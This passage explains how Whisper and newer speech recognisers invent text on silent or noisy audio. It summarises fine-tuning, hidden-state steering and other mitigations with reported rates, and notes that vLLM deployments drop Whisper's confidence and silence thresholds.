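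Training a model to stay silent can also make it miss real speech. The Malay version, in the last row of the table, invented much less text but missed more than half of the phrases that people actually said. To address this, Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model had examples of when to write them and when not to. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without a voice, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

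Other researchers have changed Whisper's internal workings, much as the translation study did with Gemma. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that the encoder's internal state indicates whether Whisper is about to invent text. Adjusting that state lowered the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

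Newer speech recognisers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, which learns to recognise uncertain audio, produced text for 4.5%.

Whisper's original software checks confidence with a threshold on the transcript's log-probability and uses another threshold to detect silence. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, offers neither. A company that moves Whisper to vLLM loses both checks unless it builds its own.
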